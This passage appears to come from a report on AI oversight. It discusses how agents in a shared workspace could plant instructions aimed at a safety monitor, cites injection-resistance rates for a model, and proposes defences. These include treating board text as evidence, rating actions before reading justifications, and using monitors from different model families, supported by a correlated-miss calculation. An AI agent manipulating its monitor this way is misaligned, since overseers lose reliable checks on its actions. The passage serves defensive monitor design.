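This evidence concerns analysis after the event, and Wijk and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison. A researcher could give a monitor the same actions with and without the agents' justifications and see whether its ratings change. Varying the amount of text from the board would show whether long exposure matters.

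Agents could also write instructions aimed at the monitor. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in text from outside sources, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Even at the higher rate, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed. These tests covered models doing tasks rather than monitoring other agents, so the rate for a monitor could be higher or lower.

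A builder can reduce the risk by giving the monitor the agents' original instructions and marking everything from the board as evidence, not as permission. The monitor can rate the agents' actions before it sees their explanations. It also shouldn't share a workspace with the agents.

Another safeguard is to run the monitor on a different model from the agents. Anderson argues that when something in a shared environment makes one instance misbehave, other instances of the same model are likely to follow. A monitor running on that model could be vulnerable to the same text. He recommends always using a different model for the monitor, preferably one from a different family, and says that using a different family is still unusual.

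The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two monitors each miss a fraction $m$ of cases, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each monitor misses 10% of cases ($m = 0.1$), two independent monitors miss the same case 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, so half the benefit of adding the second monitor is lost.

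A monitor from another company may be worse at interpreting the agents' shorthand, and the builder may have to send confidential transcripts outside its own company to use it. Its errors may still overlap with the first monitor's, since models from different companies often learn from similar data. Before adopting one, a builder could run both monitors on the same planted failures and count how many both miss.
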